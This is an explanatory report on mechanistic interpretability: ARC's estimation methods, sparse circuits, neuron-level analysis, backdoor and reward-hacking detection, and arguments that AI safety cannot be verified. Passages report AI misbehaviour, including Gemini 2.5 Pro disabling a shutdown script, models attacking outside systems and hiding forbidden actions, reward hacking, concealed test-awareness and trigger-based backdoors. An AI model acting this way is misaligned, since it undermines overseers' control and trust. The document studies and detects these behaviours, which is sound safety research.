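ARC issued the 432-parameter network as a public challenge, and nobody appears to have met it. One reader, Keane, found that when the largest number comes before the second-largest, the neurons switch off in a pattern that depends on the gap between the two. This improves on the original analysis, though Keane added, "There is definitely more to the picture than what I currently understand!" Specialists also still struggle with other small networks. For example, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* invites people to work out how a network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

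ARC's recent progress has been with untrained networks, whose weights are random, which makes their combined effect easier to calculate. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates, layer by layer, how the activity inside a network will be distributed, starting from the known distribution of inputs. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

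The results for rare events matter more for safety. $N$ test runs reveal little about outcomes much rarer than 1 in $N$, as the rule of three shows. ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in $N$ to within 30%, using about as much computation as $N$ runs. If it worked on trained networks, developers could estimate the chance of a disaster that had never occurred in testing.

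The method does not yet work on trained networks. Training creates particular patterns among the weights, and the method ignores most of them because they hardly matter in a random network. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. When ARC announced a public contest in 2026 to improve it, ARC said that good estimates for trained networks were still hard to produce "even for tiny models". Entries closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, and even the winning method will apply only to random networks. Winer writes that ARC does not have a single non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to find the structure that training creates and use it in an estimate. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

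Even if a network were fully explained, people might not be able to read the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts the partial, human understanding that most researchers seek with the "full, algorithmic understanding" that ARC wants. In ARC's plan, a computer program would take in the explanation and produce the estimate. Engineers could then have a reliable figure for the risk of failure without understanding the reasons for it.

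### From toy networks to language models

Before AlgZoo, researchers had worked out how small networks check whether brackets match and how they do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). In the best-known case, a modular addition network in effect turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Each explanation identifies a recognisable method that covers the network's whole task. ARC acknowledges that this work aims at full understanding, but doubts that the field is close to achieving it for the AlgZoo networks.

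In language models, researchers have only been able to explain one behaviour at a time. In 2022 a group studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model finds it roughly by detecting which name has already appeared twice and copying the other one. Even for this choice between two names, the circuit, or set of connected parts responsible, included more than two dozen attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones and have 64 channels each. The researchers did not try to explain the layers of neurons between the heads, according to Leo Gao of OpenAI in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

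One suspected reason for the complexity is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, a hypothesis called superposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this overlap during training. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections has little opportunity to do many unrelated jobs.

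The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One of the tasks was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, since Python requires a single quote to match a single quote and a double to match a double. The circuit has four main components:

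- One neuron is active whenever a quotation mark of either kind appears.
- Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- One channel in an attention head uses the first neuron to find where the opening mark was.
- Another channel in the same head copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, takes their average over all the text so far, and uses two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a stray opening bracket in a comment before the list would raise the average and that a very long list would dilute it. Both caused errors when tested on the complete model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a related method.

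The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to predict failures on kinds of input they had not tried, which is impressive evidence that they had understood something real. A tester who tried only short lists would never have found the problem with long ones.

Gao and colleagues still explained only a few small behaviours of the sparse models. They examined three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the third, which tracks whether a variable is a piece of text or a set, they could describe the main steps but not explain every part. OpenAI says large parts of what the sparse models compute remain unexplained.

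Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will probably never match the best models. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote. The same procedure worked less well on a different task, and they call the results preliminary.

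Later work suggests that the readable parts extend beyond a few hand-picked circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can give a meaning to a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that even in ordinary models, single neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Knowing what each weight means would still fall short of explaining the model, because one weight can play different roles in different circuits.

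### Is the circuit what the model really uses?

The usual way to check a circuit is to switch things off. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a simple version, for a model trained on children's stories. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". The researchers defined two scores:

$$F=\frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}\qquad C=\frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

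$P_{\text{full}}$ is the intact model's probability for the right word, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with only the circuit working, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with everything except the circuit working. A perfect circuit has $F=1$, meaning it can do the job alone, and $C=0$, meaning the model cannot do the job without it. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached an $F$ of 0.95 or higher.

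Gao and colleagues used a similar test, but froze the other parts at their average activity instead of setting them to zero. They acknowledge that this test does not perfectly measure faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation describes the computation the model actually performs.

The search picks whichever few parts can do the task once the rest are frozen, but the intact model might use those parts differently or combine them with others. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments and got the same main results, but he also found evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations.

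A related problem affects cross-layer transcoders, a tool for tracing circuits in ordinary language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the tool on a toy model with known workings. The model reached its answers in several steps, but the tool could represent it as a collection of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. Similarly, someone might work out 3 × 4 + 5 by multiplying and then adding, while an observer concludes that they had memorised 17. That explanation fits this sum but wouldn't help the observer predict what the person would do with a new one.

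A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, would catch more of these mistakes. Researchers make every replacement of the model's internal activity that the explanation says should not matter. For example, if an explanation says that a neuron responds only to the type of quotation mark, they replace its activity with its activity on a different text that has the same type of mark, and the model should behave as before. If performance drops, the explanation has left out something that matters. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits would require some version of this test.

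In his essay, Gao admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker measures that can show progress. This is reasonable in a young field, but it means that a high published faithfulness score shows only that a circuit passed the test the researchers chose.

### The case for an "interpretable GPT-1"

Gao still thinks full understanding is the right goal, although Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned away from it and some critics doubt that any person could hold the whole explanation in mind. One of his reasons is that behaviour alone often cannot show whether a model is honest or scheming. He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by having it print occasional messages, which each give a little information but can lead a programmer to misunderstand the program. A debugger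 shows the program's internal state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

His other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of telling which changes will break it than developers who only know that it has worked so far.

Gao proposes to develop better measures of understanding and use them to improve the methods until researchers have an "interpretable GPT-1". This would be a model as capable as OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, but with workings people can follow. Studying it might reveal patterns that recur in larger models and so help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao does not expect sparse training itself to scale to the most capable models, and he concedes that full understanding might be impossible.

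The argument for fully understanding a network is stronger than the evidence that anyone can do it. A debugger is useful even to a programmer who does not understand the whole program, so much of the benefit Gao describes might come from partial understanding. Ruling out a hidden fault would require full understanding, and the existing circuits cover far too little of the model for that.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that every trained network has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a calculation they have studied. He puts the odds below even that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI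 makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

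## How much of the largest models can researchers explain?

Most researchers who study large language models aim for less than the full explanation ARC wants. They want to know what a model's parts do so that they can catch or change particular behaviours, but they disagree about what the parts are. For years most of the field thought single neurons were too muddled to study directly. In late 2026 several groups reported that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had thought, and researchers are now arguing about how much this helps.

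### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A well-known paper on superposition, quoted in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, says it would be "very convenient" if each neuron in an image network responded to one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons do work like this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes one that detects cars partly by checking for wheels underneath. He adds that when the company's researchers turned to language models, they found that most neurons were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

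Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example from an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher who labels it a "cat detector" will misinterpret its response to cars and won't foresee that switching it off may affect more than the recognition of cats.

The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network makes room for extra concepts by overlapping them. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 might mean "chair", and 2 and 3 might mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but $n$ neurons form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10,000 neurons form about 50 million.

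The drawback of the extra room is interference. If a sentence mentions a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, so "bread" seems to be present too. This does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once, and most concepts are absent from most sentences. But a researcher can't tell from neuron 1 alone which concept is present, because it fires for both cats and chairs.

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, is only one possible cause. For example, a network could represent one concept by making two neurons positive, and another by making the first positive and the second negative. Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its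 own.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If concepts are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. From 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the idea, which works like this:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity in one place as a list of numbers, $x$, for each word.
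2. The autoencoder turns $x$ into a much longer list, $h$, in which nearly every entry is zero.
3. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from the few entries that are not zero. Each entry has its own fixed pattern of activity, $d_j$, and the autoencoder adds these patterns together in the amounts that $h$ gives.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the rebuilt activity accurate while using few entries.
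5. People, or another AI model, read the texts that activate each entry most and give it a name. A named entry is a feature.

In a common version, training minimises

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_j h_j d_j\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j$$

where the entries of $h$ cannot be negative. The first term measures the error in rebuilding $x$, and the second penalises activity in $h$. In the example above, the autoencoder could rebuild "neurons 1 and 2 are firing" with two entries, one per neuron, or with a single entry for the pair. The penalty favours the single entry, which means "cat".

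Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". When the researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

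The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity poorly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at one layer with the best autoencoders' reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To trace a circuit of features, researchers would have to replace the activity at several layers at once, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

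### Google DeepMind gives up on complete reverse engineering

In December 2025, Nanda's Google DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to work out everything a network does. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues blame part of their slow progress on how they had used sparse autoencoders. They had spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct a network's activity more accurately with fewer features. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody knew how useful small improvements to an imperfect one were.

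Researchers learned more from practical tasks, but most of the results were disappointing. A detector built from a few readable features generally coped no better than an ordinary one with unfamiliar kinds of text, though researchers had predicted it would. Sparse autoencoders also did badly at removing knowledge from models. In Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoder features were no better at suppressing evaluation awareness than patterns found by simply comparing sentences. Sparse autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers had used them to discover, for instance, that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about the person or thing in a question.

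The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its internal workings. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

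The team thinks networks contain some readable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Nearly all the successes so far concern the readable structure.

Some critics replied that the field was giving up. One argued that researchers who plan backwards from a practical payoff rarely make the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theories they had not yet invented. Another warned that the new approach combines the drawbacks of both alternatives, because researchers still do the slow work of looking inside a model but drop any project that does not beat easier methods, even if it would have taught them something.

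Nanda and colleagues admit that "in a strictly technical sense" they are giving up on complete reverse engineering, which they don't think is necessary to reduce the risk from advanced AI. They accept that open-ended research might produce bigger breakthroughs and want some people to continue it, but they think the field does too much of it.

How convincing this is depends on whether the aim is to reduce risk or to rule out hidden faults. The team's evidence is mostly about one tool, sparse autoencoders, which could have disappointed either because networks are too messy to explain or because the tool was designed to find the wrong parts.

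### The return to single neurons

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the tool was the problem. He helped find the original evidence for superposition and now believes he misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) re-examines a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image network InceptionV1. A signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. If so, later neurons should have read the combination back out, but none did. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

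InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed impossible to interpret, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network using newer architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Superposition predicts that a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in the same neurons. Cammarata compared versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found that the smaller ones instead used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

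The figure that attracted most attention came from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts the two sides, or "poles", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed.

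Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number, because it depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training continued, and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the mixtures that look arbitrary.

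That explanation could be too flexible, because a person who knows that a neuron responds to two things can often think of a path from one to the other. Cammarata has better evidence because he watched neurons develop during training, but a stricter test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do next.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests at Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its neurons sit in groups called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with a simulation based on the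 descriptions. Where activity was strong, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. Using the descriptions, they could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive because it involves inputs that nobody had tried. But the descriptions work best when a neuron is very active, and the researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

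The researchers argue that weakly active neurons matter little. At each layer, the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons. For each word, they kept the 320 most active and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, for example, the probability the model gave to the right word would fall by about 6% on average.

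Arora and colleagues reported in January that circuits built from neurons could be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. If this holds generally, researchers could work without an autoencoder and avoid the errors it makes in reproducing the model's activations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at what activates it. A neuron can only add or subtract varying amounts of one fixed pattern, so its contribution may stay the same when its inputs vary widely. For example, one neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely.

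The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a given contribution means roughly the same thing in most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure covers only what a neuron contributes at a single moment. It does not measure the share of neurons that serve different purposes at different times, so it does not confirm Cammarata's 90% figure.

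### Bigger models use more neurons for each word

Goodfire's figure of 2.9% came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models. For each one, the researchers measured how many neurons the model had to keep active on each word for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose with size in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

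| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per word or word piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

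At one second per neuron, a person would need about 80 hours to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons involved in producing a single word. Explaining one behaviour might require far fewer neurons, since many of them probably adjust the odds only slightly. But explaining everything a model does takes more work as models get larger, even if every neuron is perfectly readable.

The count of 320 neurons also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every word and which Goodfire's test left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When the researchers ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. That is still a small share, so Goodfire's main finding still holds, though less strongly.

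In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron that receives only certain words will seem selective because it cannot respond to words it never receives. When the researchers sorted the same words with a standard statistical method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which word is being processed.

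The choice of texts raises a similar problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should be most useful in situations nobody has seen, and asks which texts Goodfire used. Neurons may look simple on ordinary web pages but behave differently on nonsense, on attempts to trick the model, or on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, help someone predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

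### Why readable parts do not add up to an explained model

Even if Cammarata's percentages hold for every large model, which sceptics doubt, nobody would understand 2–4% of the poles in the largest Gemma 3. That model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles, so roughly 50,000 to 110,000 poles would be unexplained.

Even a complete list of neurons would not explain how they work together. Describing some of the neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network did not explain its accuracy. In a language model, an explanation would also have to cover the attention heads and how small errors in thousands of descriptions add up.

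A judge can also be highly accurate and still make many errors. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 10,000, and a judge with a good description of the neuron is right 95% of the time, both for passages that activate it and for those that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge will probably spot the one that activates the neuron but will also wrongly flag about 500 others.

The unexplained remainder would be less worrying if it affected all behaviour slightly. The danger is that it could contain the whole mechanism for something rare. Loss is an average over a great many words, so it barely registers rare events. If a change to the model raises the loss by $\delta$ on a fraction $f$ of words and has no effect elsewhere, the average rises by

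$$\Delta L=f\,\delta$$

Suppose a behaviour matters on one word in a million, and switching off some neurons makes the right word there about 22,000 times less likely. The loss on that word rises by $\delta$, which is about 10, but the average loss rises by only 0.00001. If the model's loss is 2, the 2.9% that Goodfire's test allowed is 0.058, or 5,800 times as much. Bushnaq made a related point about sparse autoencoders in 2024, warning that a tool could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, while the loss rose by only a fraction of a unit.

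Goodfire's test would not necessarily discard a rare mechanism. If the mechanism's neurons are very active when it is triggered, they will be among the 320 that the test keeps. But researchers describe neurons mainly from the texts that activate them, so if their collection of texts doesn't contain the trigger, the description will leave out the neurons' role in the mechanism.

Backdoors show how difficult this is in practice. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering the models' activity in a chosen direction. A direction derived from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models worked no better than random ones. A direction derived from the trigger itself worked better,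 but someone who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and other methods may do better. However, the researchers had the advantage of knowing that every model contained a backdoor.

### What partial understanding can already do

Partial understanding is more useful when people know roughly what they are looking for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons whose descriptions suggested they would respond to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers that other researchers had trained on labelled examples. Because the method requires no labelled examples, it could be most useful against a new kind of harm on which nobody has yet collected data.

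Adding the fixed pattern of one of these neurons to the model's activity steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Auditors can also use neurons to see how further training has changed a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with backdoors, models that had begun to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow task, and models that had picked up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. The changed neurons helped reveal the hidden behaviour. An outside auditor would need access to both versions' weights to do the same.

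In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found that they could detect reward hacking in real time. Researchers can use such a probe without understanding how the model plans to cheat.

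Anthropic has trained models to describe a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two modified copies of the model they were studying. One turns a record of the model's activity into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. They trained the pair to make the rebuilt activity as accurate as possible, so the text has to carry information about the original. The rebuilt versions captured 60–80% of the variation in the original activity.

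The method helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions also revealed cases in which the model appeared to suspect that it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

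But the descriptions sometimes include false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, they might mention a king who does not appear in it. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means, as they did with the training data. The method is good at suggesting what to investigate but weaker as an explanation, because one network that nobody fully understands is describing another.

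### Will Anthropic reach its 2027 aim?

In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5–10 years an "MRI for AI" would be able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

Interpretability has since become a routine part of Anthropic's work, and the company stated in October 2026 that all its recent system cards include evidence from it. But Anthropic has fallen short of a more modest plan. In the May version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it promised that by 1 October it would use interpretability in systematic assessments of its models and validate its methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. It did only some of the validation it had intended, and on 19 October it retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would help most.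 The current roadmap contains no target for interpretability.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's researchers had also moved away from their long-term attempt to understand models' mechanisms fully, and now concentrate on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read the text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate real incidents, in which models have attacked outside systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two best-known company teams had therefore both turned away from full explanation by the time the new results on neurons made it look somewhat more achievable.

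Anthropic may still be pursuing the 2027 aim, since detecting problems is closer to the team's new work than to its old programme. But the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two limitations relevant to that aim: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some may misbehave only in certain contexts, in ways that are harder to find than it expects.

It would also be hard to know if the company had succeeded, because showing that a method finds "most" problems requires knowing how many there are. Amodei describes an exercise in which one group planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The organisers of such an exercise know how many faults there are, but nobody knows this for a model that a company is about to release, so a team can't count the problems it has missed. The evidence so far supports the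 narrower claim that these methods find some important problems that other tests miss.

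## Does greater competence put a system beyond human understanding in principle?

Researchers may explain so little of large models today because their field is young, but some writers think the limits are permanent. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can make advanced AI safer but never completely safe. He also quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that people who call something "impossible" may mean that someone has proved it impossible from stated axioms, or merely "I can't see any way to do that." Of the four main arguments for a permanent limit, the one based on a mathematical theorem has the least to do with competence.

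### No procedure can check every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about what programs do, meaning which output, if any, they give for each input. A property of this behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Never revealing a password is an example. Rice proved that no procedure can take any program whatever and always decide correctly whether it has a given non-trivial property. The argument about AI then runs as follows:

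1. An AI system is a program.
2. Safety is a non-trivial property of what a program does.
3. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program.
4. Therefore no procedure can sort all possible programs, AI systems included, into safe and unsafe.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker. Take any program M, any input for it, and a program U that everyone knows to be unsafe. Now write a new program, T, which first runs M on that input, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like U. If M halts, T goes on to do what U does, so it is unsafe. If M runs for ever, T never reaches its second step and never outputs anything, so it is safe. The checker's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether M halts, which Turing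 showed no program can always do. (If a program that never answers counts as unsafe, the same trick works with a safe program in place of U.)

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more intuitive version, in which a program contains a copy of the checker and runs it on its own code. The program then misbehaves if it passes the check and behaves well if it fails.

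These limits do not depend on intelligence. Rice's theorem applies to payroll software too, and engineers can still verify some programs. As Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether each possible program has a property, but it does not rule out deciding this for a particular program. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can completely verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe.

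Developers can take advantage of this, because they only have to verify the system they intend to run, and they can decline to run one they can't verify. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from parts and operations already proven to have the desired property. For example, a network that should output a probability might output 1.7. If a final step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, every output will lie in the right range, and nobody has to understand the network to know this. A property such as never harming anyone is much harder to build in, partly because someone would first have to define it.

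The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory and time. A fixed network that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. Prompts of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, allow $2^{800}$ inputs, or more than $10^{240}$. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the same point with chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions. A computer that examined a billion positions a second would need about $3\times10^{27}$ years to examine them all. For fixed systems, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires, which a cleverer method than trying every case can sometimes reduce.

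Fox also objects that people apply Rice's theorem too broadly. It covers only what a program outputs, but some important properties also depend on how the program produces its output. A version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, even if its answers were the same. Fox therefore rejects a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. The same objection would apply to a safety requirement with a deadline, such as braking in time. Such properties may still be undecidable for other reasons.

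### What if the system rewrites itself?

Verifying that one version of a system is safe does not show that the next version will be. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to its own program. His proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, staying safe through the change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

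The conclusion goes too far. Imagine a program that prints 10, then rewrites itself to print 12, then 14, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but we can prove that every version will print an even number because the rule for the changes is simple and known. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out a method that would work for every program such a rule might apply to, but not a proof about one particular program.

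Developers would probably still have to restrict how a system may change itself, for instance by accepting only changes that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. That seems fair, though nobody knows how much ability a system would lose.

### Is a larger mind too big to understand?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy also argues that some possible minds are too large for any person ever to understand fully. He reasons that a human brain can be in only a finite number of states, while there is no limit to the size of possible minds, so some of them have more states than any brain.

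The argument also depends on the false premise that a person must have a separate brain state for every state of the thing they understand. A child who knows how to add one can work out the next reading of a mechanical counter with any number of digits, even a counter with more states than the child's brain, because one short rule covers every reading.

Yampolskiy's better argument, however, starts from the fact that not everything has a short rule. A useful explanation of a decision has to be simpler than the complete model that produced it, yet still contain everything relevant. He compares this to compressing a file without losing information, which is not always possible. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N-1$ shorter strings, so every lossless method leaves at least one $N$-bit string unshortened. No such method can shorten more than about 1 in 1,000 of these strings by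 11 bits or more. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions of a superintelligent system will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

The counting argument is correct, but it applies to strings in general, and most strings are random. Training selects weights that do well on data full of regularities, which gives researchers some reason to expect shorter explanations. Counting can't settle whether any are short enough, because that depends on the trained networks themselves. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is right that the existence of processes a person could grasp is only an assumption, but their absence is also an assumption.

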